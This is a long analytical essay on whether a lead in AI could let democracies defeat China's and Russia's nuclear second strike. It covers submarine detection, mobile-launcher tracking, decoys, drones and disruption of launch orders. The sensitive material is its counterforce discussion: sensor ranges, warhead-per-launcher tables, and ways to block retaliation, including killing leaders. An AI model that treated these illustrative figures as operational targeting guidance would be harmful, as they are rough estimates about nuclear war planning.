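1. A large enough AI lead gives democracies military superiority over China and Russia.
2. Military superiority lets democracies constrain the Chinese and Russian governments.
3. China and Russia each have a second-strike capability.
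4. A second-strike capability protects a government's vital interests, because an attack on them risks nuclear retaliation.

The two claims about the arsenals describe the present, and China is working to keep them true. *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*, from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, links China's new silos and focus on launch readiness to several goals, including making its forces more likely to survive an attack and countering American advantages.

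All four claims can be true unless a constraint touches vital interests. Suppose a coalition of democracies demands that Beijing shut down an AI surveillance system that Chinese leaders believe they need to stay in power. The coalition's drones could sink the Chinese fleet, and its hackers could black out Shanghai. If military superiority settles the matter, Beijing must give in. But if a second-strike capability protects vital interests, Beijing can refuse and warn that an attack on its leadership would bring nuclear retaliation. The coalition would then have to decide whether ending the surveillance was worth the possible loss of several cities.

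A defender of the case can avoid this conflict in four ways, and each changes a different part of the argument.

| Way to avoid the conflict | What it changes | Main support in the texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI defeats the deterrent | China and Russia lose their second strike | *Situational Awareness* |
| The aims stop short of vital interests | Democracies constrain rivals only on lesser matters | The noninterference guarantee in *Situational Awareness*; the lower levels of Amodei's September plan for coordination |
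| The pressure is economic or political | Military superiority does little of the work | Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*; Anthropic's *2028* |
| The regime loses power gradually | Retaliation has no clear trigger | Amodei's January scenario, with the roles reversed |

### Defeating the deterrent

Aschenbrenner is the only one of these writers who says that AI would probably defeat a rival's deterrent. Amodei says only that some methods of doing so are possible, and he lists them to warn democracies about their own forces. The same methods would threaten Chinese and Russian forces as much as Western ones, and blinding early-warning satellites might hurt Russia and China more, because Russia keeps its silo missiles on alert and China seems to be moving towards launch on warning.

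A general lead in AI would not be enough to defeat a second strike. Bauschard calls Amodei's argument about China an "incomplete link chain" and asks whether any supposed advantage works reliably outside a benchmark, can be deployed at scale, defeats the other side's countermeasures and lasts beyond the next model release. His questions concern AI competition in general, but a disarming strike would have to meet an especially high standard. An attacker could not rehearse it against the real opponent, would have to succeed almost completely on the first attempt, and would learn of any mistake when the opponent's surviving missiles arrived. A model that wrote better code than its Chinese rival, or even designed better drones, could be years from meeting that standard.

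### Stopping short of vital interests

Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain includes an American promise of noninterference, so it avoids the most dangerous demand even though he believes AI could defeat China's nuclear deterrent. If the United States could destroy China's nuclear forces, Chinese leaders would have to rely on American restraint, and a later president could break the promise. If it could not, the arsenal would help to enforce the promise. The bargain would therefore probably be more stable if AI failed to defeat the deterrent.

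The September plan for coordination with China also begins with modest demands. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei describes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Beijing would give up little by accepting the ban, and Amodei wrote in January that even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. China would give up more by agreeing to slow down or pause, but if the agreement applied to both sides, China would not have to accept a permanent American lead.

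But AI itself may be a vital interest. Amodei expects powerful AI to be "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation". Aschenbrenner writes that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently. If Chinese leaders agree, they will not see second place in AI as a minor concession. The more important AI is, the more reason democracies have to want the lead and China has to refuse to concede it.

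A secure deterrent makes this problem easier to solve. A government that cannot lose its nuclear forces can fall behind in AI and still expect to survive, so it risks less by accepting limits. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player AI race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for an agreement both sides would rationally accept. The article applies the model to statements by American officials, including US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that if China led in AI, "nothing else would matter". Taken literally, that includes nuclear weapons. If they do still matter, the winner's advantage is smaller than Bessent implies, and an agreement is easier to reach.

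### Economic and political pressure

The June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is easier to reconcile with nuclear deterrence than the others, because its coalition puts pressure on autocracies by denying them chips and making membership attractive. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a news article in The Decoder, describes the coalition as an alliance of like-minded democracies that use supply chains and export controls to separate themselves from autocracies.

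Anthropic's *2028* is similar in this respect. The company says the word "race" falsely implies a finish line, and describes a continuing contest on four fronts: the capability of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic change. A country could lose ground on all four without being attacked.

Beijing could not credibly threaten nuclear war over a Dutch company's refusal to sell it chipmaking machines. Beijing has more proportionate ways to respond. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Washington wants to hold China back without prompting it to further restrict the rare earths used in guided missiles and drones. In 2025 the two governments agreed on a truce in which China guaranteed rare earth supplies in return for lower tariffs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points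 out that American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

Economic pressure can still threaten a country's vital interests if it is severe enough. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Chip controls are much milder than an oil embargo, but they would seem harsher to a government convinced that a country's ability to defend itself will depend on AI.

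If the conflict is avoided this way, military superiority has little use beyond defence. The coalition could limit China's markets, slow its AI companies, and perhaps persuade other countries not to buy Chinese systems. It would find it much harder to make Beijing stop repressing its own citizens this way, because the surveillance system Beijing built in Xinjiang did not need the best American models.

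### Undermining a regime without a clear trigger

The takeover without warning that Amodei feared in January could in principle also happen to an autocracy. Democracies could weaken its government with information its censors could not block and covert work by their intelligence services, both of which he has proposed. If the government lost control gradually, its leaders might never reach a point when launching missiles made sense. But his January essay presents a takeover that triggers no nuclear response only as a danger, and does not suggest it as a strategy.

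The end of the Soviet Union is the best evidence that something like this can happen. In 1991 the Soviet government had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but they did not prevent its collapse. The republics were leaving, the economy was failing, and there was no attacker to retaliate against. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" fits this precedent better than a military defeat. But the collapse had mostly internal causes, and historians still disagree about how much Western pressure contributed, so it doesn't show that a foreign government can cause one deliberately.

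Amodei also gives a reason to doubt that the scenario would work as well for a democracy acting against an autocracy. He worries that autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda and AI strategic advice "structurally tend to favor autocracies". An autocracy trying to influence a democracy could use the democracy's open media and buy data about its citizens, while a democracy trying the same in China would face censors, state-controlled networks and a security service already looking for foreign influence.

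A democracy that respected Amodei's proposed taboo on mass surveillance and propaganda would have to rely on truthful information and ordinary espionage. Those methods might embarrass the Chinese government, but Amodei's scenario depends on tools that could control a population.

Beijing could also decide for itself when an influence campaign had become an attack. A threat to use nuclear weapons in response to foreign broadcasts would be hard to believe. It would be more believable if the campaign had turned army units against the leadership, or if the leaders thought it had. The lack of a clear trigger might protect the country running the campaign, but it might also lead that country to cross Beijing's threshold without knowing it.

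### What doubt about the deterrent justifies

A democracy that is unsure whether its nuclear deterrent would survive a Chinese lead in AI has good reason not to fall behind, but that uncertainty is not a good reason to rely on AI to defeat China's deterrent. To see why, let q be the probability that a large AI lead lets one side defeat the other's second strike.

Suppose first that China might take the lead. Losing its independence would cost the democracy L, and keeping up in AI would cost it C. Keeping up is worthwhile if

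q × L > C, or q > C / L

If the loss would be 100 times as large as the cost of preventing it, a probability of just over 1 percent is enough.

Now suppose that the democracy has the lead and is considering an attack on something the Chinese government would risk nuclear war to keep. It gains G if China's deterrent fails and suffers damage D from retaliation if the deterrent works. The attack has a positive expected value only if

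q × G > (1 − q) × D, or q > D / (D + G)

If the damage would be 100 times the gain, the democracy needs to be slightly more than 99 percent sure that the deterrent will fail. The ratios are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that China would always retaliate if it could, which overstates the danger somewhat. But for any probability of failure between about 1 and 99 percent, the sensible policy is to keep up in AI and act as though China's deterrent works.

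Both essays seem to fall within that range. Amodei compares no probabilities, but he doesn't need to, because being "not totally sure" is more than enough to justify insurance. Aschenbrenner thinks it "likely" that superintelligence could destroy an adversary's deterrent in advance. Even if "likely" meant 90 percent, a government that acted on it would accept a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. His claim could still affect negotiations, because China might give way if it feared that its forces were vulnerable. It might instead respond more dangerously, depending on what each side believes about the other.

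### The defensive reading of Amodei

Amodei's defenders can accept this calculation and say that his argument never required AI to defeat China's deterrent. In his nuclear passage, he is answering people who think democracies can safely fall behind in AI because nuclear weapons will protect them, so he only has to show that this protection might fail. Taiwan and Ukraine have no nuclear weapons, so for them the objection is weak even if every existing deterrent is secure. His advice that nuclear-armed democracies should protect their forces also fits this defensive reading.

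A defensive policy can justify seeking a lead, not only parity. Governments know only roughly how capable a rival's AI is, so a country that aimed for parity might discover too late that it was six months behind and falling further behind. A lead provides a margin for error. NDTV reports that the September essay urges democracies to maintain a lead "as large as possible", which is more than a margin for error requires but is still compatible with defence.

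The follow-up, published on 30 November 2026, makes the same point more simply. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

This is a strong reply on defence. It also covers deterring an attack on Taiwan, because drones that sink an invasion fleet would not directly threaten China's nuclear forces or its government, although defeat might. It doesn't cover the hope in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a dominant coalition could limit what autocracies do to their own citizens. Uncertainty about Western deterrents doesn't show how to constrain a government whose own deterrent works. For that, Amodei would have to rely mainly on the economic and political pressure he describes in June, and accept that it may achieve much less than he hopes.

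Beijing might see a lead that democracies want for defence as a threat. The Atlantic Council notes that American strategy already includes keeping the ability to strike an opponent's nuclear forces, to limit damage if deterrence fails. Chinese planners have to consider what that policy would mean if the United States also had much better AI. They have the same reason to doubt their deterrent that Amodei gives for doubting the West's, and the same reason to think the stakes are too high to take a chance.

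## Could AI find the submarines and mobile missiles?

An attacker would have to search for only some of a rival's weapons. Silos and air bases don't move, and in peacetime China and Russia normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their missile submarines in port. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Govind Pimpale, 2026) concludes that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the easiest disarming strike, because only the few submarines at sea would be hard to find. In a crisis, both countries would send launchers onto the roads and more submarines to sea, and the attacker would have far more to search for.

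Fixed weapons have already become easier to destroy. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that an American land-based missile had about a 54 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and more than 74 percent by 2017. For submarine-launched missiles, the chance rose from 9 to 80 percent. They argued that better remote sensing was also exposing weapons that survive by hiding, such as submarines and mobile missiles. Whether AI could expose them fully depends on what detectable traces they leave and how much of that reaches a sensor.

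### What gives a submarine away

A missile submarine is a steel vessel about 170 metres long and 13 metres across. Its machinery and propeller make sound, its hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and its wake may reach the surface. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reviews ways to detect these effects and expects sound to remain the most important. Sound can travel a long way through water, whereas seawater blocks most light and radio waves. The table gives the detection ranges that Stefanick and Pimpale report.

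| Method | What it detects | Reported range | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long passive array on the seabed | Sound from the submarine | 5–63 km if it is slow, 50–90 km if it is fast | Noise in the sea |
| Passive array towed by a ship | Sound from the submarine | 1–6 km if it is slow, 3–49 km if it is fast | Noise in the sea |
| Active sonar at 10 kHz in the Yellow Sea | Echo from the hull | 3.5–5 km, sometimes more | Reveals the searcher |
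| Low-frequency active sonar | Echo from the hull | roughly 50–100 km | Reveals the searcher |
| Magnetic sensor | Distortion of the magnetic field | about 1 km; 6 km claimed for a quantum sensor | Signal fades very fast with distance |
| Satellite lidar | Laser light reflected from the hull | depths to about 200 m | Cloud |
| Satellite radar | Wake at the sea surface | works mainly on fast, shallow submarines | Depth, low speed, wind |

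Passive sonar uses underwater microphones and makes no sound, so a hunting submarine can use it without giving itself away. It shows the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the hunter has to manoeuvre or compare several arrays to locate the source. The passive ranges in the table come from Chinese researchers, who estimated how well American and Japanese equipment could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a channel about 250 km wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. Submarines are now so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

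Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. But the target can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo. An American submarine using active sonar in the Barents Sea would reveal its position to the Russian navy, which could use active sonar there freely.

A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor has to become eight times as sensitive to double its range, and a thousand times as sensitive to detect a submarine at 10 km instead of 1 km. A sensor that sensitive would also pick up many other metal objects, including decoys. Better magnetic sensors would therefore be most useful once a hunter knows roughly where to look.

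Satellites could search a whole ocean without a starting point. They could use lidar, which measures how long laser light takes to return from an object. Stefanick estimates that a satellite moving at 7,000 metres a second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a 10-metre-wide hull three times. At one joule per pulse, the laser would need about 2 kilowatts, which is demanding but conceivable. Cloud is harder to overcome, since it typically covers between half and nearly 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale replies that an attacker can choose when to strike, and might wait until clear weather had revealed every submarine. The weather would have to clear over all the patrol areas at about the same time, and the submarines would have to be shallow enough to see.

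Radar works through cloud but detects only what happens at the surface. In simulations by Chinese researchers, the chance of detecting a submarine's wake fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. A missile submarine on patrol can usually stay slow and deep, but it can't go as deep in the Yellow Sea, which is nowhere deeper than 140 metres, as in the South China Sea, parts of which are several thousand metres deep. Radar therefore threatens Chinese and Russian submarines in shallow home waters more than American ones in the open ocean.

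Pimpale is more hopeful about neutrinos, particles that every working reactor emits and no shield can stop. But they pass through detectors almost as easily as through a submarine's hull, which is why Super-Kamiokande, a detector in Japan, uses about 50,000 tons of water. Researchers have recently detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kg, but nobody has shown that such a device could find a submarine across an ocean.

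### Searching for a moving target

The software that processes sonar data has to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint signal is a submarine or noise. If a network made a million such decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in 10,000, its operators would receive 100 false contacts an hour. Stricter software would report fewer false contacts but miss more real submarines. Better software can improve this trade-off without removing it.

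Even with perfect software, a search takes time. Imagine a submarine somewhere in a million square kilometres of sea, an area somewhat smaller than the Barents Sea. A hunter that can detect it from 5 km away and searches at 20 km/h covers 200 square kilometres an hour. Ten hunters would cover the whole area once in 500 hours, or three weeks. If the submarine stayed still, they would find it. Since it moves, it may enter water they have already searched. In the simplest model of random search, the probability of having found it after time t is

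P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the time needed to cover the area once. Reaching 95 percent takes about 3T, which is nine weeks here. Reaching 99 percent takes about 4.6T, or nearly 14 weeks. If AI doubled the detection distance, it would halve these times, which would be a large improvement but still leave the hunters searching for more than a month. The numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the hunters never chase a false contact.

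The hunters also have to avoid detection. Suppose the defender's sensors detect intruders at an average rate a, and an intruder finds the missile submarine at an average rate b. The probability that the defender detects the intruder first is a / (a + b). If the defender has enough sensors to make a three times b, it will detect the intruder first in three cases out of four. The defender can place those sensors near its own coast, connect them by cable and protect them with aircraft. These protected home waters are called bastions, and both China and Russia are thought to use them.

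An attacker could avoid much of this search by following each submarine from port. The United States did this to Soviet submarines during the Cold War, helped by their noise and by the narrow seas between Greenland, Iceland and Britain that many of them had to cross. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". This is the best evidence that a large power's missile submarines can lose much of their protection without their owner knowing.

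Repeating it would be harder now. Newer Russian submarines are much quieter. Chinese ones are still noisy, but a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough to find with high certainty once a crisis began. The United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022, compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985. A missile submarine can also lead its pursuer past its own side's sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing".

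Underwater drones could add to the number of vessels hunting submarines. They are cheaper and quicker to build than submarines, and AI could make them better at navigating and making decisions on their own. But a small drone cannot carry the long sonar arrays that detect faint sounds, and most drones cannot follow a nuclear-powered submarine for weeks. Pimpale suggests giving them small nuclear reactors, which he thinks might take a year or more to develop. The drones would also have to report what they found, and an underwater signal strong enough to reach a distant receiver might reach the defender too.

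### What AI could add under water

AI would help most by combining weak evidence. At present, sensors often process their own data and send only a short report of each detection's time, place and uncertainty. This suits slow communication links but discards signals too faint to count as detections on their own. If several sensors sent their raw data to one place, software might match five faint signals to the path of a single submarine. A neural network could also learn how a submarine sounds in different seasons and at different depths.

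Stefanick accepts that combining raw data in this way produces better tracks. But it also requires far more communication, through cables and satellites that an enemy can cut, jam or destroy. Tracking software can also lose its target beyond a certain density of false alarms, even with unlimited computing power. Sound weakens as it travels through the sea, and background noise in the South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. AI can make better use of the sound that reaches the microphones, but it cannot recover sound that does not reach them.

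In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, published in *International Security*, Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. He examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only using AI to process passive sonar data could improve detection. He calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

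Others expect much more. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University report that looks ahead to the 2050s, says in its subtitle that the task of keeping submarines hidden "may be insuperable". An article from City St George's, University of London, suggests the oceans may become transparent by the 2030s as AI moves from assisting detection to organising the whole search. Finabel (2026), a research centre for European armies, also thinks unmanned systems and advanced computing may help break the stalemate between submarines and their hunters. These are forecasts about combinations of technologies, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a system that can track missile submarines across an ocean.

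The disagreement depends partly on how fast research will go. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), considers a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing research ten times faster by 2030, producing a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last one first deployed, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The paper offers this as a thought experiment and makes no predictions. Still, it exposes a weakness in estimates like Stefanick's and Sanchez's, because "the next 20 years" is reassuring only if research continues at roughly its familiar pace.

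A tenfold speedup would be hard to achieve, however. If a share f of a project cannot go any faster, AI can speed up the whole project by a factor of at most 1/f, however quickly it does the rest. Suppose sea trials and sensor construction take up 30 percent of the time needed to develop a detection system. Even instant design and analysis would then make the project only about 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require the slow part to be 10 percent or less. AI might reduce the number of sea trials by simulating them, but the simulations would depend on measurements of real oceans and real submarines, and Russia and China try to keep data about their submarines secret.

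Pimpale thinks that AI might overcome enough of these obstacles. He imagines a leading country in the mid-2030s whose AI does most programming and much engineering. Since signal processing, data fusion and drone navigation are mainly software, he expects them to improve quickly. He estimates that a country with a sufficient advantage could then build the necessary surveillance system in two to four years. He concedes that no single technology would be decisive, and he is least sure whether AI could speed up the manufacture of sensors and satellites. His estimate is a judgement about an imagined future, whereas Stefanick's detection ranges come from studies of existing equipment. It is still more useful for assessing a democratic lead than a general prediction that the oceans will become transparent, because he identifies what the leading country would have to build.

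The advantage from a lead in AI would depend on which country held it. American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, so China would need some kind of global search to find them. The United States knows roughly which seas to search for Chinese submarines, but would have to search close to Chinese aircraft, ships and sensors. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a five-layer Chinese network, from the seabed to space, meant to make it harder for American and allied submarines to hide. If the network works, it will also help protect China's missile submarines from the American submarines hunting them.

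### Following a launcher on land

A mobile launcher is easier to see than a submarine because a satellite can photograph it while it is on an open road. An attacker still has to detect it, tell it apart from other trucks, follow it, and hit it before it moves too far.

Radar satellites can do the first of these by day and night and through cloud. Pimpale writes that they pass over a given area about once every 30 minutes. Optical satellites need daylight and clear skies, but they can look straight down into deep valleys that mountains hide from radar, which views the ground from the side. A launcher crew that knows when the satellites are due can wait in a tunnel or under a bridge and drive on after they have passed. Enough satellites would close these gaps. Pimpale believes that a constellation able to track trucks across a whole country could be built without any advantage in AI, and the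 United States plans its first launches of such a system for 2028.

A satellite in a geostationary orbit stays above the same part of the Earth, which avoids gaps in coverage, but its images are less detailed. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that China's Ludi Tance-4, the first radar satellite in such an orbit, has a resolution of about 20 metres. At that resolution, a 20-metre launcher would be about one pixel. Satellites in low orbits produce much sharper images, but each one soon passes over the horizon.

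AI would speed up recognition more than any other step. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment says that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Other countries can train recognition software on pictures of the launchers China shows at parades in Beijing. But trucks far outnumber launchers. If the software examined 100,000 heavy trucks and mistook one in a thousand for a launcher, it would report 100 false launchers, while China has 132 real launchers for intercontinental missiles.

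Following each launcher from its garrison would avoid having to recognise it each time it was seen. But tracking software could lose the launcher whenever it entered a tunnel with several other trucks. The crew could stop inside, change places with another vehicle, or leave hours later. If the software had a 95 percent chance of picking out the right vehicle at each tunnel exit, its chance of still following the right one after 20 tunnels would be about 36 percent (0.95^20).

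A correct sighting also goes out of date. A launcher moving at 40 km/h for 20 minutes can be anywhere within about 13 km of where it was seen, an area of about 560 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay reduces it by three quarters. The table assumes that the launcher can drive in any direction and, for illustration, that one warhead disables a launcher within 3 km.

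| Time from last sighting to arrival | Distance the launcher can travel | Area to attack | Warheads per launcher, at least | For 132 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 2 | 264 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 5 | 660 |
| 20 minutes | 13.3 km | 560 km² | 20 | 2,640 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 45 | 5,940 |

On these assumptions, the 1,770 or so deployed American warheads could not cover every Chinese launcher after a 20-minute delay, but they might after a 10-minute delay. Far fewer warheads are needed if a launcher is on a single mountain road with no turnings. A 20-minute delay then leaves about 27 km of road to cover, and five warheads would be enough. China hides launchers in mountain tunnels, which protects them from view but may also limit where they can go.

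AI could cut the time needed to examine an image from hours to seconds, but an intercontinental missile would still take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China. An ordinary ballistic warhead cannot follow a moving target after separating from its missile. Pimpale thinks that submarine-launched missiles fired from near the coast could reach inland targets in about 10 minutes. An attacker with continuous tracking might also send a launcher's latest position to a warhead that could manoeuvre on its way down. Either approach would require new weapons or unusual deployments that the defender might notice.

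Specialists disagree about how close countries are to being able to find, track and destroy mobile missiles. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, describes a growing ability among major powers to destroy them. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald argues that scholars have greatly underestimated the difficulty of tracking them, because they assume that crews will operate the missiles badly. Lieber and Press analyzed remote sensing mainly for North Korea. China is about 80 times as large, and its crews have more places to hide.

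Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, also modelled an American first strike in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. He argued that Beijing had relied on an attacker being unsure that it could destroy all of China's nuclear weapons. Wu's model predates China's new silo fields and most of the recent growth in its arsenal, which give an attacker many more targets. His argument about uncertainty still applies to the mobile force, but better tracking would directly reduce that uncertainty.

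### Decoys, nets and false data

An attacker learns about hidden weapons only through signals, which the defender can change. A navy can record the sound of a missile submarine and play it on a loop through an underwater loudspeaker. Shallow water removes some of the high-frequency detail that would distinguish the recording from a real submarine, so the decoy becomes more convincing with distance. Russia's Rubin design bureau says its Surrogat-V underwater drone has a range of more than 1,400 km and can imitate a submarine and leave a false trail, but the drone's actual performance is unknown.

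On land, a defender can cover a road with metal netting that blocks radar, as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. Opaque cloth on top would hide the road from cameras too. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who works with Winter-Levy on AI and deterrence, stresses how simple many of these measures are. A country doesn't need AI as good as its opponent's to cover a road or build a false launcher. One decoy for each of China's 132 launchers would raise the number of warheads needed in the 10-minute case from 660 to 1,320. Two would raise it to 1,980, which is more than the United States has deployed.

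Pimpale expects the attacker to respond to each countermeasure. Satellites might use lasers to detect exhaust gases rising through a net, and the defender would then have to seal the tunnel, ventilate it or switch to electric launchers. He admits that the lasers could not distinguish a launcher's exhaust from another heavy truck's. Long sealed tunnels could protect the launchers, but they would be expensive, fixed structures that an attacker could see and bomb. China and Russia might still prefer the tunnels to leaving their launchers exposed. It is uncertain how quickly each side could adapt, and a defender that did not know about the new satellites would have no reason to start adapting.

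Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches. Software learns from examples what a launcher looks like and how it moves. If China guesses what American software has learned, it can build decoys that match, or drive its real launchers as if they were ordinary trucks. Jammers can also add false reflections to a satellite's radar image, although this requires precise knowledge of the satellite. AI could help coordinate hundreds of these false signals so that they are consistent with one another.

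To measure how often its software misses submarines or launchers, the searcher would also need to know where they really are. American forces can test detection systems against their own vehicles and learn something from Chinese exercises. But finding a launcher that isn't trying to hide is little evidence that a system could find one that is, and a clever opponent would save its best deception for a war. The United States now has to think about hiding launchers too. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling 2026) examines how American mobile missile launchers, which do not carry nuclear weapons, could survive against China's military.

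Deception has limits too. Decoys need crews, fuel and maintenance, and a decoy that never behaves like a real launcher will eventually be recognised. Winter-Levy does not rule out periods in which one side can find most of the other's submarines, as the United States sometimes could during the Cold War. Even then, the attacker would have to find the missile submarines, the launchers and the rest of the nuclear force at the same moment. How many it could safely miss depends on how many of the remaining missiles it could stop.

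### Could drones get close enough?

Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones would avoid many of these problems by going to the weapons. A drone inside a garrison could show which trucks carried missiles and which were decoys, and one attached to a launcher could transmit the launcher's position from inside a tunnel or as soon as it came out. Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers showed that small drones can reach nuclear forces deep inside a country, at least when those forces are in the open at known bases.

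The difficulty is that a search needs many drones and secrecy needs few. If each drone has a probability p of being discovered, the chance that the defender finds at least one of n drones is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 100,000 drones had a one in 10,000 chance of discovery, the defender would have a more than 99.99 percent chance of finding at least one. Even if each drone's chance were one in a million, the defender would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one in a fleet of a million. These figures assume that each discovery is independent. In practice, a defender who captured one drone would know what to look for, and soldiers could then search every garrison and patrol road. They could also move the launchers before the attacker was ready.

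The drones would also need energy and a way to communicate. A very small battery cannot power a flight of thousands of kilometres, so something larger would have to carry the drones into the country, or agents would have to release them there. Once in place, they could save power by staying still, but reporting by radio might reveal them. AI could make them better at navigating, hiding and choosing when to transmit. Nobody has demonstrated such drones at the scale Aschenbrenner describes.

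Submarines would be harder for drones to follow than launchers. A drone would have to attach itself to the hull in a guarded port, or keep up with the submarine at sea. Stefanick points out that a hidden tag's signal would have to be strong enough for the attacker's distant forces to detect, so the defender could probably detect it too. Divers or underwater robots can also inspect a hull before a patrol. A drone small enough to escape that inspection would have very little power to send a signal through hundreds of kilometres of water.

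## Could AI block a launch order or intercept the surviving missiles?

An attacker that missed a few submarines or launchers could still escape retaliation by stopping the launch order from reaching their crews or by shooting down the missiles they fired. AI would help with both. Blocking an order is largely a problem of software and communications, where AI systems are already strong. Interception depends more on hardware, because the attacker would have to build thousands of interceptors and place them where they can reach a missile in time.

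### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control works as a chain. Satellites and radars detect an attack, analysts judge whether the signals are real, and leaders confer and decide what to do. Officers turn the decision into a coded order, and communications networks carry it to the crews, who check that it is genuine before they launch. In *On the Precipice*, a study of the American system for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) explains that nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work without such an order. These requirements conflict, because every check that makes an unauthorised launch less likely also adds a point at which a genuine order can fail.

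American planners therefore built alternatives into most steps. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Orders can travel by several kinds of radio and by satellite, and if the command centres on the ground stop working, crews aboard E-6B aircraft can relay orders to submarines and launch land-based missiles themselves. China's system is simpler and newer, with no Cold War equipment to replace. China can therefore adopt modern technology quickly, but it probably has fewer old, unconnected parts to fall back on.

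How long an attacker would need to disrupt the chain depends on the weapon. A country that relies on launch on warning has less than about 30 minutes to complete every step, so even a short delay could mean its silos are destroyed before it can launch. A submarine at sea has no such deadline and could launch days later, so the attacker would have to block the order until it had found the submarine. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a cyberattack might be most useful for gaining time in this way.

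### Where the chain could break

An attack on warning satellites could delay the moment when leaders learned that missiles were coming. But losing the satellites would alarm them, and they might send their launchers out of garrison. Operators also know that warning systems can be wrong. A training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack, which led American forces to raise their alert level. During one of these alarms, according to Pimpale, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, learned that the warning was false about a minute before he planned to call the president. The Defense Department then called for confirmation from two sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. That rule protects well against false alarms but is less effective when an attacker hides a real launch.

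Deceiving the people in the chain of command, which Amodei worries about, would be hard on the necessary scale. Crews check that orders are authentic, and a forged order to hold fire would probably face much the same checks as a forged order to launch. Propaganda urging officers to disobey would have to persuade the crew of every surviving submarine and launcher.

Killing the leadership is an older way to block a launch order. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that in the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a launch. An assassination, perhaps by AI-guided drones, might leave the country less able to retaliate until it was clear who had taken over. Goldstein and Salib expect a government that feared this to give more people the authority to launch.

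Britain and Russia have already prepared for the loss of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. In it, the prime minister may instruct the commander to retaliate, so the submarine might not need a new order from London to launch.

Russia's equivalent is Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. Accounts differ on how automatic it is. Winter-Levy says its designers meant it to retaliate automatically if it determined that the leadership was gone. Pimpale says it passes launch authority to people in a bunker, who decide whether to fire. He relies on an interview with Danilevich, a retired Soviet general, who said planners had considered full automation but rejected it because it risked an accidental war. In either version, killing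 the president and his generals would not prevent retaliation. Pimpale thinks the handover would take at least tens of minutes, which might give an attacker time to destroy the silos but would not protect the attacker from a submarine's missiles.

Some command posts are also very hard to destroy. Lalwani says some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. An attacker may already know where such a bunker is, so better AI surveillance would help little.

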